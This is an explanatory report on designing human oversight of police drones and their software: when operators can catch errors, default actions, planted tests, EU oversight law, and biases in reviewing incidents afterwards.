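Skydio has also softened its position. In 2020 it promised not to put weapons on its drones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said some of the company's earlier statements had been wrong, and that it was not Skydio's place to tell customers what they could do. Bry was answering a question about the military, and no police department is known to have armed a Skydio drone. But a department that wanted to might now meet less resistance from the manufacturer than in 2020.

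## Designing the time and means to intervene

A police department can set limits on its drones itself rather than leave them to the manufacturer. It can decide which actions the software may start, when officers may act on what the drone shows, and what happens if the operator doesn't respond. These decisions largely determine how much time the operator has to catch a mistake.

### A five-step procedure

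A department could make these decisions in the following order:

1. List every action that the drone, the software or the operator can take, and sort the list by how easily someone can undo each one.
2. Measure the time margin for each action (the intervention window minus the time the operator needs), using the slowest tenth of responses as well as the typical ones.
3. Choose who must act. That person has to be able to see the error, have a way to stop it and be free to use it.
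4. Set the default action, which is what the system does if that person doesn't respond in time.
5. Test the design with the operators who will use it, on the real controls and at the workload of an ordinary shift. If they are too slow, change the design and test it again.

The first step is to sort the drone's actions by how hard they are to undo, because only those that are hard to undo need careful timing. Some actions are only partly reversible. An operator can recall a drone, for example, but can't undo the filming it did on the way.

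For the third step, the instruction to "supervise the system" is too vague. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, found this ineffective and frustrating, and wanted a clearer idea of their role. A drone operator would benefit from a short list of errors to look for, such as the tracker switching from one person to another when they cross paths.

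### What happens when the operator is silent

The default action is easy to overlook because two opposite designs can look the same on screen. In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6, it chooses an action, tells the person and goes ahead unless the person vetoes it.

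An approval design and a veto design could both show an operator a gunshot alert with a button beside it. If nobody presses the button, the drone stays in its dock under the approval design and takes off under the veto design, whether the operator agrees with the alert, is busy with another drone or has left the room. Under the veto design, nobody can tell from the log whether the operator agreed or was absent unless the system also records who opened the alert.

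The better default depends on how often the software is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 100 alerts arrive, 10 of them false, and the operator fails to respond in time to one in five. When they do respond, they always decide correctly. Approval then blocks 18 useful flights and allows no needless ones, while veto blocks no useful flights and allows 2 needless ones. If *q* is the share of alerts that are false, approval does less harm when:

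harm of a wrong action ÷ harm of a missed action > (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

The formula doesn't depend on how often the operator doesn't respond, as long as silence is equally common for true and false alerts. In the example, requiring approval is better only if a needless flight does more than nine times as much harm as a missed one. That is unlikely, so a veto is the better default for these launches. If half of New York's unconfirmed gunshot alerts were real gunfire, the threshold would fall to about 1.2, but a needless flight would probably still do less harm than reaching a shooting late.

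The formula gives a very different answer for force. On the earlier estimate, a school drone company would receive thousands of mistaken alerts for every real attack. If its drones used force on every alert that nobody vetoed, almost all their victims would be innocent. Requiring human approval first would be the better default unless missing a real attack did thousands of times as much harm as using force on an innocent person.

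Requiring approval stops a drone from acting when the operator is absent, but not when the operator clicks "yes" out of habit. A veto is weak if the operator has too little time to use it. At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's automation scale, the person has "plenty of time to stop it". Williams's drone pilots took more than 20 seconds on average to respond, even with an audible alert, so a 20-second countdown to launch would have been too short.

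### An experiment with fewer options

Offering the operator fewer options might also save time and prevent mistakes. The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* tested this, and *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes it in more detail. The results cover 274 members of the public, who each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone in flight.

After 30 seconds an alarm sounded, and the screen highlighted a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. Participants watched for another ten seconds. The video then disappeared, and they had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at another location. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, simulated AI software greyed out all but four, two or one of them.

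Accuracy improved significantly only in the group with one option left. That group also decided faster, felt less responsible for a crash and found the work less meaningful than participants with two or six options did. The gap in meaningfulness grew during the session. Average decision times ranged from about 3 to 4.5 seconds, so most participants finished well before the limit.

Cutting six options to two may have helped so little because the researchers kept the correct action and the wrong one that people in an earlier study had chosen most often. The software mostly removed mistakes that few people would have made. On the first flight, the published figures imply that participants with two options were right about 48% of the time, no better than chance. Those with six were right about 33% of the time, but the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant across all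 nine scored flights.

This suggests that a police department should find out which mistakes its operators make before it simplifies their controls, because removing a button that nobody presses by mistake won't improve the operators' decisions.

The experiment can't show whether operators would catch a mistake by the software. In the nine scored flights, the software always left the correct action available, so the group with one option had no wrong action to choose. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants could reject all the options, but they seldom did, perhaps because rejecting them couldn't save the drone either.

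Unlike most police flights, every flight also ended in a crisis that an alarm announced. The participants weren't trained operators, and nobody was in danger. The results are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a police operator would notice that a tracker had switched to another man.

The finding about responsibility may be more useful. Participants with two or four options felt about as responsible as those with all six, so a department can probably remove some options without making operators feel much less responsible, as long as they still have a real choice and not just a button to confirm what the software has in effect decided.

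### Seven remedies compared

A department can give operators more time to intervene, help them respond faster or reduce the number of errors that someone has to catch. Each approach has drawbacks and can stop working without anyone noticing.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | The operator starts checking sooner | False alarms | Operators mute it, or respond no faster than before |
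| Holding position until the operator confirms | The drone or the officers wait, which lengthens the window | The suspect may escape, or a victim may wait longer | Operators confirm almost everything within a second |
| Reversible first step | The response begins with something that people can undo | The final action comes later | Officers treat the first step as proof |
| Limits set before flight | Nobody has to stop an action that the system can't take | The limit also blocks some useful actions | Staff grant exceptions routinely |
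| Second person for grave actions | Another person may see what the operator missed | Several seconds and more staff | The two people never disagree |
| Planted test errors | Operators keep looking, and supervisors learn what they miss | Staff time, and the risk of misleading officers | Operators catch planted errors but miss real ones |
| Manual practice | Operators keep the skills they need when the software fails | Slower work during practice | Scores fall when the software is off |

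Of the first five remedies, earlier warnings have the best evidence. Williams's pilots took about half as long to respond when an alert came with a sound. But that alert came from a system that could measure the paths of other aircraft. A tracker that has switched to the wrong man may be unable to detect the error, though it could still warn the operator whenever two people overlap in the picture.

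In the earlier 12-second example, such a warning might cut the slower operator's noticing time from 4 seconds to 1, raising the time margin from −1.5 seconds to +1.5. But if only one overlap in 50 causes a switch, 49 of every 50 warnings will be false, and operators may begin to ignore them.

If officers hold their position round the corner for ten seconds while the drone operator confirms a man's identity, the window for intervention grows by ten seconds. Waiting would be a bad policy if the man were attacking someone. The evidence from police work is mostly anecdotal, such as the taco restaurant call in Chula Vista, where the operator had time to keep watching.

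The taco call also shows the value of a reversible first step. Sending a drone to look did not commit anyone to treating the man as armed, whereas a radio report confirming a gun would have been hard to take back. Launching a drone first fails as a safeguard if the launch itself makes officers more certain of the threat, for example because a dispatcher tells them "the drone is going to the shooter" when the alert is still unverified.

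Limits set before takeoff don't depend on how quickly the operator reacts. A geofence, for example, can keep a drone away from a hospital's helicopter route even if nobody is watching. A drone with nowhere to attach a weapon would be harder to misuse than one restricted only by a written limit, such as New Orleans's ban on armed drones, because someone can rewrite the ban.

A second person will often miss the same wrong tracks as the first, because two men in dark jackets look alike to both of them. If each person misses 30% of wrong tracks, together they will therefore miss more than the 9% expected if their misses were independent.

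The second person should therefore judge the video without seeing the software's mark or hearing the operator's opinion. Even then, a 5-second check would make the attentive operator in the tracking example half a second too late, instead of leaving 4.5 seconds to spare. Second checks suit actions that can wait, such as using force against a man who has barricaded himself alone in a house.

### Planted errors and manual practice

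Operators may go for weeks without seeing a wrong track, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people searching images for a target missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one in a hundred did. Planting wrong tracks makes them more common, and a supervisor who knows where they are can count how many the operator catches.

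Airports already test screeners with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was a test. Police need more caution with planted errors, because officers could act on one before anyone explained it. A department could plant false gunshot alerts and have the software cancel them before a drone takes off. It should test whether operators notice a drone tracking the wrong target only on recorded or simulated chases.

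Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose detection tests to measure both human skill and automation bias. A drone department could adapt the idea by showing operators similar clips under three conditions:

- With the software's marks hidden, to measure how well operators recognise people unaided.
- With correct marks, to measure how much the software helps.
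- With marks on the wrong person, to measure how often operators follow a mistake.

Suppose operators notice that a different man is in the frame in 8 clips out of 10 when the software's marks are hidden, but in only 5 out of 10 when it has marked him as the suspect. The mark probably caused the three additional misses. If the score without marks falls from 8 to 6 over a year, the operators are probably losing skill. Two planted errors a week would give a department about 100 a year, enough to estimate its overall catch rate to within about 10 percentage points.

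There is evidence from other professions that people do lose skill. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies at several medical centres. After the centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort may explain part of the drop.

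Gan and Gan's own mathematical model explains why better software can make this problem worse. In their illustration, an organisation with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works. It therefore sees little reason to pay for practice, and catches only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. An organisation with a less informative checker catches 86.8% of errors in normal use and 75% at the first failure. These figures come from the model's assumptions, so they show what could happen but are little guide to how likely it is.

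Other regulators require a minimum amount of practice. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. If they fall short, they must complete 40 hours under supervision. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

A police department could set similar minimums, but it should choose carefully which skill they cover. According to research that Gan and Gan cite, airline pilots who rely on automation keep their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Drone operators may similarly remember how to steer but get worse at telling two people apart. Operators should regularly practice following people by eye in recorded chases, with the software off.

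The department also has to record whether the practice happens. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government inspector found that the agency wasn't in a good position to determine how often they did. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people out of oversight work to protect their attention. Drone operators could use that time to practise.

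Training that starts after a problem appears may be too late. In another of Gan and Gan's calculations, people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The organisation would have to start with about 37% more skill than it needs to avoid falling below the minimum before the training takes effect.

### The procedure applied to five actions

The table below applies the five steps to the main actions in a drone response. The margins are based on times from earlier examples. Many of those times are assumed, so a department would have to replace them with its own measurements.

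| Action | Can someone undo it? | Example time margin | Who must act | Default if nobody responds | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on an alert | Yes, by recalling the drone | About +48 s, for an 88 s flight and a 40 s response | The operator | The drone launches but doesn't record on the way | Planted false alerts during a busy shift |
| Tracking a suspect | Partly, because the right man may be gone | +4.5 s for an attentive operator, −1.5 s for a slower one | The operator, after a warning that two people have crossed | The software removes the "suspect" mark | Wrong tracks in recorded chases |
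| Identifying an object | Yes, until someone acts on the label | +20 to +60 s, if officers arrive 40 to 80 s after the drone and a check takes 20 s | The operator, before seeing the software's label | The label doesn't reach officers | Clips of guns, phones and lighters |
| Radio report | Only until officers act on it | +2.5 s for an attentive operator, −2.5 s for a slower one, if officers act after 14 s | The operator, with officers repeating the correction | Officers treat the report as unconfirmed | Time from the visible error to the officer's reply |
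| Force by drone | No | About −7 s, for a fast strike from 10 m | Whoever authorises the attack, before it begins | The drone doesn't attack | Drills with bystanders, armed staff and people who surrender |

The table sets different defaults for different actions. A drone that launches without approval can do little damage if it doesn't record on the way and the operator can recall it. A software label such as "weapon" should be withheld until the operator confirms it, because once it reaches officers it can affect how they interpret the man's next movement. Confirmation takes a few seconds, but an operator who sees the gun can still warn officers immediately.

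If two people cross and the operator doesn't respond, the drone keeps filming by default, but the software stops marking anyone as the suspect, so officers know they have to check for themselves. In a crowd, people may cross every few seconds, and the operator could reselect the suspect so often that they stop looking at him properly. The department would have to test whether this default catches more wrong tracks than it causes.

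The radio row has the weakest default because officers who have heard "man with a gun" can't forget it, even if they are required to treat it as unconfirmed. It is better to take the extra seconds before the first report, unless someone is in immediate danger.

### When there isn't enough time

If the margin is negative, telling operators to pay closer attention is unlikely to fix the problem. The slower operator in the tracking example worked without a pause and was still 1.5 seconds late. The department has three choices.

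Delaying the action gives the operator more time to intervene. If officers wait ten seconds before approaching the man, the slower operator's margin rises from −1.5 to +8.5 seconds. The delay makes sense if he is suspected of shoplifting, because the worst likely result is that he gets away, but it makes much less sense if he has a knife and is running towards someone.

A department can forbid certain actions. For example, it could prohibit officers from arresting someone only because the software has tracked him through a crowd. They would need other evidence, such as a face they recognise or the broken zip that the caller described. Some guilty people would escape, but officers would no longer depend on the operator to notice a one-second mistake. A department could also ban drone strikes altogether.

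Or it can move the human decision earlier and say so openly. If drones launch before anyone can check a gunshot alert, the person who really decides is whoever approved the automatic launch rule. The department could publish a notice like this:

> When a sensor reports gunfire, a drone takes off before anyone checks the alert. The chief approved this rule in March and will review it in September. We expect about half of these flights to find no shooting. An operator can recall the drone after take-off.

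Residents could then object to the rule, and the chief would have to defend its error rate. If the department wrote only that "an operator supervises every launch", residents might believe that someone had checked the alert.

A police chief can decide in advance whether gunshot alerts should trigger a drone launch, but nobody can identify a particular man before the incident. A person can still decide to begin an attack on someone they have identified, but they have to treat that decision as final because they probably won't be able to stop the drone afterwards.

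### What European law requires

The European Union (EU) has separate rules on human control of drones and on human oversight of AI, but they cover much less police work than their wording suggests.

For higher-risk drone flights that need authorisation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) requires the pilot to discontinue the flight if continuing may endanger people, property or other aircraft. The organisation operating the drone must also use controls that minimise the risk of pilot error and don't cause unreasonable fatigue.

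The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the pilot can't intervene, so a drone that flies itself to an emergency isn't autonomous if a pilot can recall it, even if the pilot would have only a second to correct some of its mistakes. Nawaz (2024), in *Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones*, criticises this all-or-nothing approach for ignoring the levels of autonomy in between.

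Even for fully autonomous flights, in which by definition no pilot can intervene, the organisation must allocate the pilot's duties, including the duty to discontinue a dangerous flight. Nawaz (2025), in *Towards regulating human oversight*, calls the treatment of these flights paradoxical and criticises the definition of "remote pilot" and the rules on drone design.

The EU's main aviation law generally doesn't apply to aircraft on police work, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) confirms in *FAQ n.19236* (2019). Under the law's first article, published by EASA as *Article 1* (2018), a country can apply parts of the law to its own police. A country that doesn't must still ensure that its police fly with due regard to the law's safety objectives.

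Under the current text of the AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. For a drone above a crowd, a safe state would presumably mean hovering or flying home, since cutting the motors could hurt someone.

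| | EU drone rules | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| When they apply | Now | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Main duty | The pilot discontinues a dangerous flight | The maker designs the system for effective oversight |
| Help for the person | Controls that reduce error and fatigue | Information about the system's limits, and awareness of automation bias |
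| Police drones | Exempt unless a country opts in | Covered only if the AI system counts as high-risk |

The dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and are later than first planned. The original general date was 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Much of the software on a police drone may not have to meet Article 14. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* says that a drone system that looks for weapons or armed people at a crime scene isn't high-risk on that basis alone. Gunshot sensors, object detectors and number plate readers also fall outside the high-risk police uses. A system with biometric capabilities, such as facial recognition, could be high-risk, but a tracker that only keeps someone in frame without identifying them probably isn't.

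These examples may change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, include similar lists and allow for later updates. For now, though, the oversight rule covers a facial recognition match but not the false "weapon" label that could lead officers to shoot someone.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate. An exemption would be easiest to defend when officers have only seconds, but that is also when a single operator is most likely to miss a mistake.

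Neither Article 14 nor the drone pilot's duty to discontinue a flight specifies a response time, so much depends on how authorities check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm in a few minutes that a drone system has a stop button. To find out whether operators press it in time, the inspector would need to plant errors and time the operators' responses, including those of night-shift staff.

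## What review after an incident can and cannot recover

After a real incident, reviewers have to work out from recordings where the error was and when it began, which a supervisor who plants a test error already knows. Reviewers usually know who got hurt before they start. They may spend weeks on a decision that the operator had seconds to make. The extra time helps them find the facts but makes it easy to forget how little time the operator had. Good records can show to within a second what the software did and what the operator clicked, but much less about what the operator was thinking.

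### Reconstructing an incident

A review of a wrong track, a false weapon report or a shooting has six steps. Their order matters because people can't give a fresh account after watching the video, and nobody can analyse footage the department has deleted.

1. Preserve the data. Someone outside the drone team copies the video, flight data, radio recording, dispatch log and software logs, and notes the software version and settings.
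2. Align the clocks of the different recordings.
3. Rebuild what was on the operator's screen, second by second.
4. Take separate accounts from the operator, the officers and the dispatcher.
5. Judge each person's decision on what that person knew at the time.
6. Look for causes in the equipment, staffing and rules that would have made the same mistake likely with someone else at the desk.

How long drone video is available for review depends on the department. New York keeps it for 39 months, but Chula Vista's policy is to delete footage after 90 days if it doesn't show a crime. A review can easily take 90 days to begin. Baltimore's policy is for its force review board to meet within 30 days of an incident or as soon as possible afterwards, and the BPD Monitoring Team's *Compliance Review Regarding the Performance Review Board* found that it frequently takes longer.

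The drone, the radio recorder and an officer's body camera may each keep slightly different time, so reviewers need to align the clocks. They can match two recordings by finding the same event in both, such as a patrol car's door closing. Suppose the drone's clock is 3.2 seconds ahead of the body camera's when the officer arrives and 3.8 seconds ahead when the officer leaves 20 minutes later. If the gap grew steadily, it was about 3.5 seconds 10 minutes after the officer arrived.

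Even if nobody corrects the gap, that is precise enough for reviewing a launch, which an operator has minutes to reverse. When a tracker switches to the wrong man, a 3-second error could change the verdict on whether the operator acted in time. In the 12-second example, the slower operator made the correction 1.5 seconds too late, but a clock that was wrong by 3 seconds could make it look 1.5 seconds early.

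The drone's stored video is not enough to reconstruct what the operator saw on the screen. The operator saw each frame slightly after the camera filmed it, and may have seen a more compressed version than the drone stored. A reviewer with the sharper copy might recognise a phone where the operator saw a grey smudge. Reviewers also need the software's on-screen marks, the map and any other drone's video that was open at the time.

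| Record | What reviewers can learn from it | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video | When an error first became visible | Whether the operator was looking at that part of the picture |
| Flight data | Where the drone was and where its camera pointed | Why the operator moved it |
| Radio recording | What people said, and when | Whether every officer heard it |
| Dispatch log | What the call-taker wrote down and passed on | What the operator heard on the caller's live audio |
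| Software alerts | Which label appeared, and when | Whether the operator noticed it |
| Operator inputs | Clicks, camera movements and overrides | Whether a click followed a check or was a habit |

Reviewers learn most by combining these records. If the tracker switched at 14:02:10, the operator zoomed in at 14:02:14 and the radio warning began at 14:02:21, the operator took about 4 seconds to react and another 7 to decide and speak. But if the operator did nothing until 14:02:40, the log looks the same whether they missed the switch or noticed it and hesitated.

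### What better logging could capture

An eye tracker could record where the operator was looking, but people can look straight at something without noticing it. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew and colleagues inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for nodules. Twenty missed the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. So an eye tracker could show that an operator looking at the map couldn't have seen the switch, but not that an operator looking at the right video took in what it showed.

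Reviewers can also identify some thoughtless approvals by their timing. An operator who accepts a gunshot alert 0.3 seconds after it appears can't have checked it, but one who takes 8 seconds may have been listening to the caller or doing something unrelated. A log of which windows the operator opened during those 8 seconds would help, though an operator can open a street camera's video without thinking about it.

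No log can show what would have happened if the operator had intervened. If nobody said "wrong man, stop", reviewers can't know whether the officers would have heard and obeyed. They could run the scene 20 times in a simulator and find that officers stop in time in 14 runs. That result would help them decide whether to change the procedure, but it wouldn't establish what would have happened in the actual incident.

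Errors that led to no complaint are easier to find if someone reviews the footage. Chula Vista's drones recorded 356 videos in March 2021, totaling over 91 hours, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023), a case about public access to that footage. The videos averaged about 15 minutes, so watching 30 chosen at random would take about eight hours. A sample that small can miss uncommon errors, but the department would learn more from it than from waiting for people to complain.

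A department that wants to be able to review decisions made in seconds should log at least the following:

- All systems' times from a single clock, to a tenth of a second.
- A recording of the operator's screens as the operator saw them, with the software's marks.
- When each alert appeared, when the operator opened it and when they accepted or rejected it.
- The tracker's confidence score, and the identity number it gives to the person it is following.
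- Every default action that the system took.
- How many drones the operator was supervising at each moment.
- Who opened the live video, including officers on their phones.
- Any later change to the log or deletion from it.

Reviewers can't find every tracking error by checking the identity number, so someone still has to watch the video. If the software mistakes one man for another, it may keep the same number throughout, although its confidence score might dip as the two men cross.

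Operators may resent such detailed logs of everything they do, and being recorded could make them more reluctant to override the software. Keeping more video also means keeping more footage of people who were filmed only because they live under a flight path. A department could keep the logs of clicks and alerts for years and delete the ordinary footage sooner, as long as someone reviews a random sample first.

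### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter in case of a flood. Of those deciding beforehand, 24% thought the precaution was necessary. Of those who learned that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Telling people to disregard hindsight didn't reduce the bias.

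Professionals also judge their peers more harshly when the outcome is worse. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases where a patient had been injured. Each case came in two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that judged the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

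A drone operator who reports "possibly a gun" after eight seconds of poor video could face the same problem. Reviewers will probably think the report was reckless if officers shot the man and the object turns out to be a phone, but they may praise the same report if it was a gun.

The best remedy is to withhold the outcome from the first reviewer. Someone else can cut the recording off just before the operator's decision and ask the reviewer what the object is and what they would say on the radio. This is harder after a shooting that was widely covered in the news, but a department could use a reviewer from another city.

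### Slow motion and intent

Reviewers often slow a recording down to see what is in someone's hand. This can help them identify the object, but it may distort their judgement of the person's intent. *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion judged the same action to be more intentional than people who watched at normal speed, partly because they felt the person had had more time to act.

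To estimate the possible effect in court, the researchers drew 1,000 simulated 12-person juries from each group of viewers. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), 39 of the normal-speed juries and 150 of the slow-motion juries would have begun deliberations unanimously ready to convict. The simulation only combined individual answers, so it doesn't show how deliberation might affect verdicts.

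Giving viewers the true elapsed time reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In four more experiments with 2,737 people, Caruso and colleagues showed some viewers the footage at both speeds, which also reduced the bias only partly.

Studies of how slow motion affects sports officials have had mixed results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that slow motion moved referees towards harsher penalties, especially for high-impact tackles. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* reports no significant difference between elite officials' ratings of intent in slow motion and at normal speed, but those officials had long practice in making very specific judgements from replays. Experienced police reviewers might resist the effect too, but their training is different, so this is not a safe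 assumption.

Slow motion could mislead someone reviewing a drone incident. It may make an officer's reflex look like a choice, or make a man lifting his phone seem to be making a deliberate threat. It can also make an operator look careless. If two men cross paths for 2 seconds, a reviewer watching at quarter speed sees the switch from one to the other take 8 seconds, and may find it hard to believe that the operator missed it.

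Reviewers should therefore watch at normal speed first and write down their judgement, then slow the video only to answer a factual question, such as when the hand left the pocket. The playback speed should stay on the screen, because people are poor at estimating it. *Time and video speed perception* cites an experiment in which estimates were off by up to 12%. Researchers at the University of Lincoln found in their experiments that viewers quickly get used to an altered speed. In *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)*, they advise watching slow-motion clips for as short a time as possible and avoiding repeats.

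### Where the camera was

Camera position also affects how people judge intent. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash cam footage*, compared footage from a camera on an officer's chest with footage that showed the officer from outside, such as from a patrol car's dashboard camera. In their first experiment, 250 people watched three real police incidents, including two shootings. Those who saw body-camera footage judged the officer's actions less intentional, by 0.43 standard deviations, and recommended less punishment, by 0.76.

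The likely reason is that a body camera rarely shows its wearer. Turner and colleagues made new videos of simple deliberate acts, such as knocking over a cup. Viewers' ratings of intent averaged 4.97 when the wearer's body was out of view and 6.46 when the arms or feet were visible. The second figure is about the same as the 6.40 for a camera off to the side. Asking viewers to take the wearer's perspective made no difference, so sympathy for the wearer doesn't seem to explain the effect.

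The last experiment comes closest to a legal review. In it, 203 adults in Chicago who were eligible for jury duty read a police report. The report described an officer knocking on a car window and startling the driver, who then sped off and crashed. Some participants also saw video from one of the two cameras.

| Charge | Would indict after body-camera video | Would indict after dash-camera video | Would indict after the report only |
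|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 48.6% | 70.6% | 73.4% |
| Battery | 52.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| Aggravated battery | 48.6% | 60.3% | 75.9% |
| Official misconduct | 65.3% | 79.4% | 78.5% |

The differences for official misconduct weren't statistically significant. People who read only the report saw the least intent but were among the most willing to indict, a puzzle that Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Judged intent therefore can't be the whole explanation. Across all eight experiments, the average correlation between camera position and judged intent was 0.30, a moderate effect.

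None of the experiments used an overhead camera. If Turner and colleagues' theory is right, drone video that shows the officer's whole body should, like dash-camera video, make the officer's actions seem more deliberate than body-camera footage does. But a drone camera usually follows the suspect and may leave the officer at the edge of the picture or outside it. Viewers might then read more intent into the suspect's movements. Research on filmed police interviews is consistent with this, since people judge a confession more voluntary when the camera shows only the suspect.

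An overhead view is very good for measuring how far apart people were and for seeing who moved first and whether bystanders were in the line of fire. It is much worse for showing faces or an object held close to the body. The greatest danger is that reviewers will forget the officer didn't have that view. The officer in the San Francisco shooting, for example, said he could see only the man's right hand.

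Playing the drone and body-camera videos side by side, with their clocks aligned, reduces this risk. The body camera sits on the chest and doesn't follow the officer's gaze, but it is a better guide to what the officer could see than a drone camera 60 metres up.

### Accounts before or after the video

Police organisations and civil rights groups disagree about whether officers should watch the video before giving a statement. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American police research group, recommended in 2014 that officers be allowed to watch it first, mainly to make their statements more accurate. In 2017, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the research group Upturn argued that watching first can change what officers remember and help them fit their account to the footage.

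Both arguments are about accuracy. Video makes an account of what happened more accurate, but it can make an account of what the officer believed at the time less accurate, and the fifth step of the review depends on that belief. An officer who has seen the drone's footage of a man holding a phone can't easily recall the moment when the phone looked like a gun.

It is better to record the person's account before showing them the video, then record anything they want to add or correct. Reviewers should keep both versions and shouldn't treat every difference as a lie, since people can sincerely misremember what they saw, as pilots did in a study by Mosier and colleagues.

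Replaying the video shows drone operators the same view they had during the incident, but it gives them a second look that they didn't have then. Before playing it, the interviewer should therefore ask what they thought the object was and when they became sure.

Past practice has often been much looser. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported an inspector's findings on the city's less serious force cases, which made up about 95% of some 1,750 incidents a year. Supervisors recorded almost none of their interviews with officers, and department policy required only one written account, from the officers' perspective.

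### Whether force review is nominal

Police departments also review uses of force, but these reviews can be as nominal as oversight by an operator who approves every alert. In the basic arrangement, a supervisor decides whether the force was justified. San Francisco supervisors must evaluate whether it appears reasonable and within policy, according to a city audit. More serious cases usually go to specialist investigators and a board.

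Cleveland, whose police have been under federal oversight since 2015, has some of the most recent figures. The Cleveland Police Monitoring Team's *2025 Use of Force Assessment* was filed with the court in February 2026. The monitors reviewed police reports and body-camera footage from 272 incidents, according to Cleveland Scene. News 5 Cleveland's *Assessment finds Cleveland police use force constitutionally in nearly all incidents* reports that they judged 97% of the force at the two lower levels, which cover non-lethal force, to be constitutional. *Cleveland Police Use of Force Meeting Federal Standards* adds that supervisors typically recognise force that breaks policy, but their paperwork and follow-through are inconsistent.

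This is better evidence than a department's own approval rate, because outsiders made the judgement. But a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that reviewers catch improper incidents. Reviewers who approve 97 of every 100 incidents may have caught every improper one if there were only 3, but they missed at least 9 if there were 12. The only way to tell which is true is to have someone else check the approved cases.

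When outsiders check internal reviews, they sometimes find failures. The independent monitor in Albuquerque, New Mexico, found that senior reviewers had twice cleared a fatal police shooting that investigators had found to be out of policy, the Albuquerque Journal reported. By then, the department's leaders had never ruled a fatal shooting out of policy. The Independent Monitoring Team's *Special Report* (2016) quotes an earlier federal finding that supervisors in the city had scrutinised officers' use of force and sought further investigation in "only a few instances" of the incidents examined.

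The California Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Review in 2025 of Use-of-Force Investigations* (2026) reports harsher results, though for prison wardens rather than police. It rated wardens' performance inadequate in 36 of 57 cases, in need of improvement in 12 and adequate in 9. These cases aren't necessarily typical, so the 63% inadequate rate shouldn't be applied to every prison, still less to a police department.

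Review that relies on officers' reports also can't catch force they don't report. KTVU's *Oakland police under-report use-of-force, department audit finds* describes an audit of 47 incidents in which officers had used force. Nobody had filled in a force report for 17 of them (36%), so even a perfect review of the reports would have missed those incidents. Drone video could help, because an auditor can search it for unreported force.

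The Los Angeles Office of the Inspector General checked reviewers' work by comparing a stratified random sample of 81 completed investigations from early 2020 with the video and other evidence. It also examined whether the chain of command had identified and dealt with any policy issues. A drone programme could do the same with radio reports of weapons, including those that nobody complained about.

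### How often reviewers agree

A department could also have two reviewers judge the same incident without knowing each other's answers. Few studies have measured how often reviewers of police use of force agree, but a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer found little agreement among doctors who reviewed 111 hospital deaths. If one doctor thought better care would probably or definitely have prevented a death, the next had a 16% chance of agreeing and an 18% chance of saying the death was definitely not preventable.

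Simple agreement can hide this. Two reviewers who each approve 95 incidents in 100 at random will agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

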